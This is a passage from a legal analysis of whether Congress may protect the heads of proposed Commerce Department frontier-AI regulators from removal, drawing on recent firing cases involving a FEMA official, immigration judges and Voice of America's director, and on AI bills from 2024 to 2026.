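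Judge Michael Nachmanoff rejected both arguments in July 2026. Applying the *Morrison* test, he asked whether the limit on removing Comans impeded the President, and answered "a clear 'no.'" He found that the Supreme Court had let Congress regulate the removal of inferior officers ever since *Perkins*, and that its recent decisions on principal officers had left that line of cases "unbroken".

The government's second argument relies heavily on Roberts leaving the *Perkins* rule out of his list of exceptions. The case concerned a principal officer, so he had no need to mention it. But a trial judge must follow a Supreme Court decision until the justices overrule it, so Nachmanoff's ruling is better evidence of what the law is now than of what the justices would do with *Perkins*.

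Nachmanoff also doubted that Comans was an officer. She wrote no rules, decided no disputes and enforced no laws against private parties. He did not have to settle her rank, because he thought Congress could protect her whether she was an inferior officer or an employee. Baker and colleagues think she probably was an inferior officer, though only because FEMA's regulations let her approve certain disaster-management costs. They note the odd result that two officials with the same title could have different constitutional status because their agencies gave them different powers. An AI director who could keep a model off the market would plainly be an officer, so she could not rely on the protection of ordinary employees if the Court abandoned *Perkins*.

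### The Board's test

Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, both military veterans, were assistant chief immigration judges in the Justice Department. On February 14, 2025, each received a letter ending their employment immediately and without explanation. Documents the government later disclosed indicated that the department had mistakenly believed both were still on probation, when employees have much less legal protection.

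They appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which Congress created to hear such complaints. The department did not dispute that it had removed them without the notice and chance to respond required by the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. It argued that Article II let the Attorney General remove immigration judges without restriction. The Board's administrative judge replied that the Board had no power to strike down statutes, and ordered the department to reinstate both immigration judges.

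The department's Office of Legal Counsel then issued an opinion that the Board had to consider constitutional arguments from agencies, and the department told the Board that the opinion was binding. On March 20, 2026, the Board ruled for the department. It said it was not deciding whether the whole civil service statute was valid, and that Congress could still protect some inferior officers. Under its test, however, an inferior officer loses protection if she has "more than limited duties" or "some level of policymaking or administrative authority". The Board decided that immigration judges had significant authority of both kinds. It dismissed their appeals because the right to a hearing was in the same section of the statute as the protection it had found inapplicable.

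Few officers would pass this test. *Brief of Professor Nicholas R. Bednar and Professor Amy J. Wildermuth* (2026), filed in the appeals court, argues that it would leave no inferior officer protected. That may go slightly too far, since a junior naval engineer like Perkins might still qualify. But a person must exercise significant authority to be an officer, and it is hard to do that without making some policy or administering something. An AI director who wrote testing standards would certainly fail the Board's test, and one who only ran a staff of inspectors probably would too.

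The Board is also no longer independent of the President. The D.C. Circuit had held that Congress could not restrict the removal of the Board's members, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place the day after *Slaughter*. Baker and colleagues add that the administration has taken tenure protection away from the lawyers who draft the Board's decisions.

Comans could bypass the Board because it hears removals made under the civil service statutes, and the government had removed her under Article II instead. The government had told the Board that the Board lacked jurisdiction over her case, then told Nachmanoff that only the Board could hear it. Judge Jesse Furman accepted the same reasoning about jurisdiction in a suit by Maurene Comey, a fired federal prosecutor. Chuzi, a lawyer for fired workers, writes in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*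 (2026) that the two rulings matter to others who received similar letters. But employees can use this route to court only when the government relies on the Constitution alone. Another argument for bypassing the Board is that it has stopped working as Congress intended. In May 2026, the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had accepted this argument, because no party had raised it, and Justices Thomas and Barrett added that the argument was wrong anyway.

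A good-cause clause would therefore give an AI director little protection if she could enforce it only before the Board. Congress could instead let her sue directly in federal district court, as it did for the independent counsel.

### The appeal of the immigration judges

Jackler and Jaroch took their case to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which reviews most of the Board's decisions. In June 2026 the court agreed to have all its judges hear the case instead of the usual three, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). In late October, Ricketts wrote in *Quick Take* (2026) that oral argument was less than two months away. No decision had appeared by December 5. Ricketts, who wants the civil service protected, thinks this may be the best case to put before the Supreme Court. She fears that *Rogoff v. Trump*,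 which is moving quickly through the Ninth Circuit, will get there first and produce a worse result.

The judges' *Corrected Opening Brief for Petitioners* (Erbe, Zelinsky and colleagues, 2026) starts from *Perkins*, arguing that because Congress chose the Attorney General to appoint immigration judges, it may also restrict how he removes them. The brief stresses that the two jurists whom supporters of presidential removal cite most often both accepted this. Taft wrote in *Myers* that inferior officers appointed by department heads could be "entirely removed from politics", and Scalia's dissent in *Morrison* allowed good-cause protection for true subordinates.

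The main modern case the immigration judges' lawyers rely on is *Arthrex*, the 2021 case on patent judges. Immigration judges have job protection under the same civil service standard as patent judges, and the Attorney General can review and reverse their decisions. In *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court left patent judges with the same combination of job protection and review by a superior. The Board replied in a footnote that the Attorney General's power of review might have limits. The lawyers deny this and add that, under *Arthrex*, a court should remove any such limit and leave the job protection alone.

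They also say that the government cannot win unless the court overturns *Arthrex*. That is an overstatement, because the justices did not examine the job protection itself in that case. Still, Roberts wrote that after the Court's repair "the President remains responsible for the exercise of executive power". That sentence is hard to reconcile with the view that job protection by itself destroys his responsibility.

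The lawyers argue that half a sentence in *Seila Law*, a case about a principal officer, cannot displace a precedent directly on point. They also ask how the independent counsel could have had "limited duties" if a mid-level immigration judge does not.

According to Bloomberg Government's summary, the Board ruled that the Attorney General may fire immigration judges and other inferior officers without restriction. It reasoned that limits on removing officers would "infringe upon the President's ability to faithfully execute the laws". The Board also described the judges as policymakers, which their lawyers call "nonsense", citing the department's own memoranda to the contrary. A defender of the Board could answer that the judges' thousands of individual rulings together determine how strictly the country enforces immigration law. The Attorney General can reverse any of those rulings but could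 hardly review them all.

The judges' brief dates from June 10, nineteen days before *Slaughter*. The precedents it relies on survived that decision, but the government can now quote Roberts's broad statements about the President's subordinates. Several outside groups have since filed briefs for the judges. The *Corrected Brief of Amici Curiae Labor Organizations* (2026) relies on *Morrison* and on the long history of a civil service fixed by statute. The Constitutional Accountability Center argues from the Constitution's text and early practice that the executive's power to remove inferior officers is limited.

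In related cases the government has gone further and argued that Article II overrides the laws against discrimination and the First Amendment. On December 1, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan rejected that argument in a suit by Tania Nemer, an immigration judge whom the department had fired during her probation. Naham (2026) reports in *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'* that the judge called the government's position "sweeping" and "without limit" and let Nemer begin gathering evidence. Nemer has not yet proved her claims, and the ruling does not concern good-cause protection. But the ruling suggests that an officer without such protection could still sue if her superiors fired her because of her sex or her protected speech.

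### The head of Voice of America

The most important ruling since *Slaughter* concerns Voice of America, a government news service for foreign audiences. In 2020 the head of its parent agency fired the leaders of several networks, and senators of both parties protested. Congress responded by allowing the agency to recommend dismissing a network's head but requiring a majority of the International Broadcasting Advisory Board to approve. The board is a separate body whose seven members need Senate confirmation.

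President Trump fired six of the broadcasting board's seven members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. That summer the parent agency tried to reassign Michael Abramowitz, the head of Voice of America, to a management job in Greenville, North Carolina, and removed him when he refused. The board had not approved the removal. On November 10, 2026, three judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld an order keeping him in office. In *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Pillard (2026), writing for the court, found the statute consistent with Article II. She reasoned that the President "can transitively control the inferior officer" if the President adequately controls a department head who can control that officer.

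The law professor Jonathan Adler objected the same day, in Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026), that a board without a quorum cannot remove anyone, so in practice the President cannot replace Abramowitz. If the Senate refuses to confirm new members, Abramowitz stays in office. Adler asks what good it does to control a department head who cannot act.

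The President emptied the seats himself and can nominate people to fill them. This only partly answers the objection, because he then needs the Senate's help to remove an executive officer, and the Court held in *Myers* that Congress could not require the Senate's consent to a removal. Here the Senate would be voting on new board members, not on Abramowitz, but the government could still make a serious argument from the resemblance. Adler expects the government to seek further review, which could give the justices an opportunity to reconsider *Morrison*.

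The broadcasting statute limits who may approve a removal, whereas a good-cause clause limits the reasons for it. Congress could do the same for an AI regulator by barring the Secretary of Commerce from firing the director without a separate board's consent. The President could fire the board's members at will, but he would have to do so openly and find replacements whom the Senate would confirm. This would protect the director from sudden dismissal without asking any court to define good cause. But it would also create the deadlock Adler describes, because even an incompetent director could not be removed while the board's seats were empty.

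### Overruling an officer and firing her

A disagreement about what it takes to control a subordinate underlies all these cases. If the AI director refuses to clear a model that the President wants released, the President can tell the Secretary of Commerce to overrule her, and can replace the Secretary if he refuses. The director keeps her job, but the model is cleared. Baker and colleagues argue that an inferior officer never uses executive power independently, because a superior always has the final say and the President can remove the superior. On this account, *Slaughter* strengthens the case for *Perkins*, because it gave the President firmer control over those superiors. They also cite Justice Story, who worried in 1833 about the President's power to remove principal officers. He took consolation that Congress could still remedy abuses among inferior officers, who he thought held perhaps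 99 in every 100 lucrative offices.

The argument is most convincing for decisions that a superior can see and reverse, but much of a regulator's work doesn't involve such decisions. The director would decide which company to inspect first, how many people to assign and which lead to follow. The Secretary might never hear of these choices, and some would leave no order to overrule. A director who disliked the President's policy could carry it out slowly while following every written instruction. Voters would blame the President for the results, though he and his Secretary would have replaced her if they could. This was Taft's concern in *Myers*. A President who cannot replace the people who execute the law controls its execution only as far as he can anticipate what they will do and issue orders about it.

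Defenders of the *Perkins* rule can answer with Scalia's view that good cause includes a failure to accept supervision. The Secretary could then give the director orders about inspections as well as releases, and fire her for ignoring them. This meets most of the objection, but the Secretary still couldn't remove an officer who obeys without conviction, and would have to prove disobedience if the director sued. That gap is serious if executing the law is largely a matter of energy and judgment, but not if it consists mainly of decisions that can be corrected.

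The existing precedents on inferior officers better support removal protection, but presidential control fits better with the reasoning of *Slaughter*. A court that wanted to respect both could let Congress protect officers whose important decisions a superior can easily review, and let the President remove at will those who run their own programs.

### Why these cases are imperfect guides to an AI regulator

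That compromise is much more likely to protect the people in these lawsuits than an AI director. Comans managed money inside the government, Jackler and Jaroch decided individual cases under rules others had written, and Abramowitz runs a news service. None of them makes policy for a private industry. An AI director might, by deciding what every frontier developer must test for, which companies need a license and when to issue an emergency order.

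Much would depend on the Federal Circuit's reasons. If it holds simply that Congress may protect any inferior officer whom a department head appoints, the director could rely on the decision almost as easily as an immigration judge could. If it rules for the judges because they make no policy, or because the Attorney General can reverse each of their decisions, the director's lawyers would have to explain why someone who writes rules for an industry belongs in the same group. The judges' lawyers argue both points, and either would be enough for their clients to win.

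An AI official protected by a new clause would also lack the support of a long tradition. The judges' lawyers warn that a ruling for the government would endanger the protection of millions of federal workers under a system that dates from 1883. Even justices who dislike limits on removal may hesitate to disrupt that system, but they could strike down a new clause for a single AI official without affecting anyone else's job.

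The existing civil service rules also would not cover every version of the AI director's post. Congress denied presidential appointees, whether or not the Senate confirms them, the right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. If a bill had the President appoint the director, a victory for Jackler and Jaroch would not give her a hearing before the board, and the *Perkins* rule would not apply to her either.

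## The officers proposed in the AI bills of 2024 to 2026

Between December 2024 and December 2026, members of Congress proposed six notable designs for a frontier-AI regulator, all inside the Department of Commerce. In two of them, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the regulator's head, which could bring her within the *Perkins* rule. In a third, and reportedly a fourth, the President would appoint her with the Senate's consent, which would put her outside that rule.

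### The Senate bill of 2024

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The President would have appointed the Under Secretary with the Senate's consent, and the appointee would have needed experience in national security. Senator Mitt Romney introduced the bill with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

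Her job would resemble that of the AI director in the earlier examples. A developer would test its model with an evaluation she had designed and send her the results. She could then open a review of up to 90 days. If she found insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, she could prohibit the model's release. The developer could ask her to reconsider, or ask the Secretary to review her decision. The Secretary would have 90 days to "confirm or change" it.

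The appeal to the Secretary covers only decisions to block a model. If the Under Secretary has blocked a model that the President wants released, the developer can appeal, and the Secretary can clear the model without anyone being fired. If she has cleared a model that the President considers dangerous, or has never opened a review, the Secretary would have to rely on whatever general authority he has over his department. Otherwise, the President could fire her, because the section that creates her post sets no term and no limit on removal, and the Supreme Court requires very clear language before it will treat an officer as protected.

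The same section does address the removal of lower-ranking staff. It lets the office hire, pay and remove up to 50 people "without regard to title 5", which contains the federal civil service rules. This was probably meant to help the office compete with AI companies for engineers, but the exemption would also make some of the people who assess models easier to fire than ordinary civil servants.

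Another staffing provision lets the Under Secretary appoint the office's "officers and employees". She could hire employees, but Congress could not let her appoint inferior officers, because she is not a department head. If one of her appointees had the power to hold hearings and impose penalties, a developer could challenge the appointment. The simplest fix is for the Secretary to make such appointments. A House Science Committee (2026) substitute for another bill, H.R. 9363, comes closer to this by having the Secretary, "acting through the Under Secretary", appoint the director of an AI center, although that wording leaves some doubt about which of them would choose the director.

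### The House texts of June and July 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing body, under a Director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce.

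The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a fairly mild regulator. CAISI would evaluate AI systems, write voluntary standards and license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers' safety practices. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an IVO. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the usual government scale. The summary mentions no limit on removing the Director.

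Obernolte introduced the successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill is H.R. 9925 and has five original cosponsors, including Trahan. It replaces the Director with an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates this post in a single line of its definitions, section 2(21), which provides that the Under Secretary "shall be appointed by the Secretary".

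That line may be an oversight. The president appoints the department's other under secretaries with Senate confirmation, and the bill has drafting errors elsewhere, such as cross-references to lettered subsections of a section that has only numbered paragraphs. Whether or not the line is deliberate, it determines which removal precedents would apply to her.

Unlike CAISI's voluntary standards, the Under Secretary's rules would be binding. Within 180 days she would have to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish and follow, establish the licensing system for IVOs, and define which changes to a model or framework trigger new disclosures. She could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a company under the act. Raising a threshold could free a developer from some or all of its duties.

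A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an IVO to judge whether its precautions were adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would not approve models, but she would have to decide whether a model had been safe enough, because she must revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified fall short of that standard. The exception is when the IVO had identified the defect and proposed an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

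H.R. 9925 would make the Secretary the only federal official who can restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can extend it only by making a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. The Attorney General, along with any state attorneys general who opt in, would sue over breaches of the reporting and verification rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

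Because of this division of work, a good-cause clause could protect different decisions under the two bills. Under S. 5616, a President might fire the Under Secretary for blocking a model. Under H.R. 9925, he would more likely want her to relax a rule, raise a threshold or revoke a strict auditor's license. Protecting her from removal would not shield emergency orders from presidential pressure, because the Secretary issues them and the President can fire the Secretary.

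### The three bills of late 2026

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that she was still in talks with Obernolte but that he had not formally joined the new version. The revised bill keeps the IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for developers, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. It also reportedly puts a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge.

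On the same day, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. The full text of the discussion draft followed on December 2, according to a release from Beyer carried by Targeted News Service.

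Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. CAISI could hold a developer to a limit on how fast its models' capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. The Secretary could block a release he considered unacceptably dangerous. He would have emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months.

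On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Formalizing it could make a considerable difference to removal law, because when approval is an informal White House practice, no officer has a statutory duty that a good-cause clause could protect.

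In the table, a dash marks a detail that neither Jacobs's November statement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison provides.

| Proposal | Head of the regulator, and who appoints her | Main powers | Who in the executive branch can reverse her decisions | Limit on removing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (December 2024) | Under Secretary for AI Safety; the President, with the Senate's consent | She sets testing standards, reviews models and can prohibit a release | The Secretary, if a blocked developer appeals | None in the section creating the post |
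| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Director of CAISI; the Secretary | She issues voluntary standards and licenses IVOs | The sponsor's summary names nobody | None in the sponsor's summary |
| H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Under Secretary for AI Security; the Secretary | She writes binding rules and licenses IVOs; the Secretary issues emergency orders | The rulemaking section names nobody | None in the clause creating the post |
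| Revised FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Reportedly an assistant secretary; the President, with the Senate's consent | IVOs assess developers; the government can block dangerous models | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Head of CAISI; — | CAISI tests models and can limit growth in capabilities; the Secretary can block a release | — | — |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Head of a new regulator in Commerce; — | Government approval before release, with IVOs doing the testing | — | — |

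H.R. 9925 and the SAFE AI draft give the power to stop a model to the Secretary, a principal officer who serves at will. This avoids most of the constitutional difficulty over that power, but it also means that no removal protection for the regulator's head could keep the White House out of the decision.

### A choice between two precedents

Different lines of removal cases seem to apply to H.R. 9925 and Trahan's revision because their officers would be appointed differently. Under H.R. 9925, a department head appoints the Under Secretary, as the Secretary of the Navy appointed the officer in *United States v. Perkins*. Under the revision, the President would appoint the assistant secretary with the Senate's consent, as with the Portland postmaster in *Myers v. United States*.

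An assistant secretary usually ranks below an under secretary, but this one would have more standing because she would have answered senators' questions in public and won a recorded vote. A Secretary might think harder before overruling her. The confirmation hearing could also expose a nominee who lacks relevant knowledge or has close ties to a developer. If Congress does not plan to protect the regulator's head from removal, these are good reasons to prefer the revision.

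If it does want to protect her, the revision gives up her best precedent, the *Perkins* rule.

### Adding a good-cause clause to H.R. 9925

If Congress amended section 2(21) to make the Under Secretary "removable by the Secretary only for good cause", a court would have to examine her appointment before considering her removal.

The Secretary may appoint this official only if she is an inferior officer under the supervision test in *Edmond*. The bill as introduced probably meets that test, because the Secretary can fire her and she therefore has a strong reason to follow his instructions. The amendment would remove that control without replacing it, which would put the validity of her appointment in doubt. If a court held the appointment invalid, a developer could challenge the rules she had issued, and an IVO could challenge the loss of its license.

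**The Secretary's power to reverse the Under Secretary.** The rulemaking section requires the Under Secretary to issue the regulations and leaves the thresholds to her judgment, without mentioning the Secretary's approval. The bill provides for expert panels to advise her on licenses, and the sponsor's summary mentions no appeal of licensing decisions to the Secretary.

The licenses carry more legal risk than the rules. Revoking a license is a decision about an individual case, so under *Arthrex* a superior in the executive branch must be able to review it. It is less clear whether *Arthrex* applies to rules. The government could argue from *Braidwood* that a Secretary's general authority over an office helps show that the Secretary supervises it. But the Secretary of Commerce would need a statute giving him comparable authority, and H.R. 9925 assigns these decisions to the Under Secretary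 by title.

If a court found that the officer had too little supervision, it would probably apply the *Arthrex* remedy and let the Secretary review her decisions. Congress could reach the same result more easily by writing that power into the bill.

The amendment creates only one layer of removal protection, because the Secretary serves at will. But if the Under Secretary had a hearing officer whom only she could remove, and only for cause, two layers would separate that officer from the Secretary, much as in the accounting-board case. The bill could prevent this by having the Secretary appoint and remove hearing officers directly.

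If the Secretary can reverse the official's decisions, the official is probably an inferior officer who is appointed by a department head and has one layer of removal protection. *Perkins* allows that arrangement, and the recent rulings for FEMA's chief financial officer and the head of Voice of America also support it. Neither her rank nor how she was appointed can answer the one serious objection that would remain, which is that she makes policy.

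The amendment's wording also needs repair, because it restricts the Secretary but does not mention the President. A remark in *Hennen* suggests that the President could not remove the officer himself, but he could cite the broader statements in *Slaughter* and argue that the amendment leaves his own power untouched. Congress would have to write that *only* the Secretary may remove her, and only for good cause. That version would protect her better but be easier to challenge, because it openly denies the President a power he may claim under Article II.

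### A clause on the Secretary's review

The following text would secure her inferior rank about as firmly as the present cases allow:

> The Secretary may, on the Secretary's own initiative or at the request of any affected person, review any rule, license, order or other decision of the Under Secretary, including a refusal or failure to act, and may approve, change or reverse it. No rule, license or order of the Under Secretary shall take effect until the Secretary has approved it or has had 30 days to review it. The Secretary may direct the Under Secretary to begin, limit or end any inspection or investigation. The Secretary shall exercise these powers in writing, with reasons, and publish each decision except for information the law protects from disclosure.

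The words "on the Secretary's own initiative," which S. 5616 lacks, let the Secretary freely choose which cases to review, as *Arthrex* calls for. If only a disappointed developer or IVO can start a review, the Secretary cannot correct a decision that satisfies everyone entitled to appeal.

The clause covers refusals because, unlike the task force's refusals in *Braidwood*, they can have as much effect as an order. An IVO cannot do its work without a license, and under a bill like the MONITOR Act, a model could not go on the market without approval.

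The 30-day delay is modeled on the waiting period in *Braidwood*. It would be too long for an emergency, but H.R. 9925 has the Secretary handle emergencies himself. The bill requires public notice and comment for every regulation, so a Secretary who substantially rewrote one might have to repeat that process. He could instead block the regulation and send it back, and under *Braidwood* the power to block seems to be enough.

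The sentence on inspections addresses the criticism in the accounting-board decision that the SEC did not control individual investigations. Sponsors are most likely to resist this part, because it would let a Secretary end an inspection of a company owned by a friend of the President, and the Under Secretary could only comply or resign. A narrower version might let the Secretary stop only investigations that had lasted longer than a fixed period, but a court would then be more likely to find the Under Secretary too independent for her rank.

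The last sentence makes the Secretary sign his name to the result, which would make it harder for him to steer cases unseen, a danger Roberts raised in *Arthrex*. It does not affect her rank, and a defender of presidential control could hardly call it a serious burden, since the Secretary could still reverse her the same day.

### A Senate-confirmed head

The same eight words would affect the assistant secretary in Trahan's revision differently. Her appointment would be valid whether she was a principal or an inferior officer, because the President can appoint either with the Senate's consent. Congress would not need the review clause to make her appointment valid, and could give her final authority over licenses and rules.

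If nobody in the department could reverse the officer's decisions, she would look like a principal officer, and under *Slaughter* the President could remove her at will. The review clause would therefore still be worth having, to keep her an inferior officer.

Even then, *Perkins* would not help her, since no department head appointed her. Her lawyers would have to argue that *Myers* concerned only the Senate's demand for a vote on removals, which is how *Morrison* treated it. They would also have to argue that *Slaughter* decided only the case of principal officers. They could also point out that Justice Story's sentence, which Roberts quoted, covers only officers whose appointment Congress cannot delegate. Congress could have let the Secretary appoint an inferior assistant secretary, though it chose not to.

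The government would answer, as Taft did, that Congress could have protected her by giving the appointment to the Secretary but chose a presidential appointment instead. The government has the better of this argument, because Taft rejected much the same claim from Myers and her side can show only that the question is open.

The number of layers of removal protection would be the same, but a court might never rule on whether they are constitutional. Under the default rule in *Hennen*, the President would hold the power to remove the officer. A clause limiting removal "by the Secretary" would not clearly limit the President, and a court could read it narrowly to avoid the constitutional dispute. The clause would then protect the officer only from a Secretary acting alone. If Congress named the President in the clause, a court could not avoid the dispute that way.

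Congress could also combine the two models. The President would appoint the assistant secretary with the Senate's consent, and she would serve at will. Beneath her, the Secretary would appoint a chief licensing officer removable only for good cause, and either the Secretary or the assistant secretary could reverse his decisions. If the Secretary alone could remove him, he would have one layer of protection and a good claim under *Perkins*. A President who wanted an IVO's license revoked could still have a superior revoke it, or fire a superior who refused. But the specialist who had examined the evidence would keep his job and could examine it again under the next assistant secretary.

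### A five-member commission

For most of the twentieth century, Congress would have given this work to a commission. Suppose it now created one outside the Commerce Department, with five Senate-confirmed members on staggered terms whom the President could remove only for good cause.

The appointments would be valid, but the members would be principal officers. If they wrote binding rules, licensed IVOs or ordered a model off the market, the President could fire them at will under *Slaughter*. *Perkins* would not apply, and a review clause could not help, because no one below the President could review their decisions.

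The commission's staff could have more protection from removal than its members. In the accounting-board case, the Supreme Court also held that the SEC counted as a department and that its commissioners together were its head. On that reasoning, the AI commission could appoint a director of licensing, and Congress could protect that director under *Perkins*. The director would have only one layer of protection, because the members would serve at will after *Slaughter*.

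Congress could instead put the five members inside the Commerce Department, have the Secretary appoint them, and add both the good-cause clause and the review clause. The conclusions would then be the same as for the Under Secretary in H.R. 9925. The members would probably be inferior officers with one layer of protection, an arrangement that *Perkins* allows on its face. If they also had fixed terms, the procedural rule in *Cook* should apply to them too.

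Five members would be harder to replace than one Under Secretary, because a Secretary who wanted a new majority would need good cause to remove as many as three of them. He could still reverse their decisions one at a time, giving written reasons for each. That would be quick for a single license but slow and conspicuous if he disagreed with most of their decisions.

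## How far the reasoning about prosecutors fits licensing and audits

A lawyer defending good-cause protection for the Under Secretary in H.R. 9925 would have to explain why someone who makes policy for an industry may keep her job against her superiors' wishes. *Morrison* seems to support a simple argument that if Congress can protect a prosecutor, who exercises a core executive power and can send people to prison, it can also protect an official who only grants licenses.

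That argument misreads *Morrison* as a ranking of powers in which Congress may protect any officer whose work is less executive than prosecution. Rehnquist upheld the independent counsel's protection because it took little control from the President when the officer had one matter and a temporary office. The President still controlled the rest of federal prosecution through the Attorney General. An official who licensed AI models, or the bodies that assess them, would hold a permanent post with authority over a whole industry, and the President would have no other department through which to pursue a different licensing policy.

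Morrison also had the Justice Department's existing policies to follow. A new AI regulator would have no comparable policies, because its first job would be to write them.

It is also doubtful that licensing is the lesser power. A prosecutor who wants to punish someone must persuade a grand jury and then a trial court, whereas a licensing official can reject an application without persuading anyone. The company can appeal, but its product usually stays off the market during the appeal.

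The comparison favors the licensing official in one respect, because Congress can let the Secretary of Commerce reverse the Under Secretary's decisions, whereas nobody could reverse Morrison's. The Under Secretary's lawyers could argue that close supervision should make up for her broad mandate, just as a narrow mandate made up for Morrison's lack of supervision. This is a sensible way to apply a test about how much control the President keeps. But the Supreme Court has never used this reasoning to protect someone who writes rules for an industry, and it fits poorly with the "limited duties" that Roberts described in *Seila Law*.

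### Comparing the regulator's functions

Congress could divide the regulator's work among several officials and protect only some of them. An official with no executive power would fall outside the rule in *Slaughter*. One with executive power would have a better claim to protection under *Morrison* if her work were narrow and temporary and involved no policymaking. Her claim would also be stronger if the executive branch would otherwise be investigating itself, which was Congress's reason for creating the independent counsel.

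**Making safety rules** is the hardest function to protect. The work is executive under *Slaughter* and covers an industry. It would also never end, because the House text of H.R. 9925 requires the Under Secretary to review her rules at least once a year. And the executive branch is not investigating itself when it writes rules for private companies.

Before licensing an independent verification organization, the Under Secretary would have to find that the organization is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its assessment plan is adequate. Because she would be deciding individual cases, her lawyers might compare her to the War Claims commissioners in *Wiener*.

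The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) gave a good reason to doubt the comparison when it rejected removal protection for members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board. It distinguished bodies that only apply settled law to facts from agencies that can also write rules, because the latter often make policy while deciding cases. The labor board announces new principles in ordinary disputes, and it had recently overruled itself for the fifth time on one question. An Under Secretary who worked out the meaning of "adequate" one application at a time would make policy in much the same way. *Slaughter*, which came later, helps her even less, because Roberts called the FTC's in-house adjudication executive without asking how much policy it made.

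If the government licensed the models themselves, each decision would concern one product, but together the decisions would determine how much risk the country accepted. A subordinate who only checked applications against written criteria would have a stronger claim to protection. Under H.R. 9925, large developers could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of their owners and contact details and paying a fee. The person who accepts those statements would have an even simpler task, with very little to decide.

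**Receiving incident reports.** A frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. These include loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report and, from 2028, send Congress and the President an annual summary that does not name the companies. An official who did only this would have narrow duties and little or no power over anyone. The conflict-of-interest argument would sometimes apply too, because an administration might want to conceal an incident involving a model it had bought or promoted.

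**Issuing emergency orders.** H.R. 9925 requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary about emergency orders but not to get her agreement. Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison. An official who can keep issuing short-lived orders has a permanent power, whereas the office in *Morrison* was itself temporary.

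**Seeking penalties.** Suing developers would most resemble the independent counsel's work in *Morrison*, and under the bill the Attorney General would do most of it. A permanent official in charge of every AI penalty case would set enforcement policy for the industry. But Congress could provide for a special counsel to investigate a single AI disaster in which senior officials may have broken the law. The counsel would write no rules, and the office would close when the investigation ended. If the Attorney General appointed the counsel, the *Perkins* rule would also support removal protection. This post would fit *Morrison* better than any other, but it would exist only after a disaster and would not regulate AI.

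| Function | Is it executive power? | Is it limited as Morrison's job was? | Would the executive be judging itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making safety rules | Yes | No | No |
| Licensing IVOs | Yes | No, though a subordinate might only apply written criteria | Rarely |
| Licensing models | Yes | No, with the same possible exception | Sometimes, if a federal agency wants the model |
| Inspections and audits that can block a release | Yes | Only if the auditor has a single, temporary assignment | Sometimes, if a federal agency uses the model |
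| Audits that only inform Congress | Probably not | It need not be | Sometimes, if a federal agency uses the model |
| Receiving incident reports | Little or none, if the office does nothing else | Narrow but permanent | Sometimes, if the incident involves a federal agency |
| Issuing emergency orders | Yes | No; each order is temporary but the power is permanent | Sometimes, if a federal agency uses the model |
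| Seeking penalties | Yes | Only if a counsel has one matter | Only if officials are suspects |

### What happens to an auditor's findings

Whether an audit is executive power depends mostly on its consequences. The main authority is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission, which administers campaign-finance law. Congressional leaders had chosen four of the Commission's six voting members. The Appointments Clause does not let those leaders appoint officers of the United States, so the Supreme Court had to decide which of the Commission's powers its members could use without being officers.

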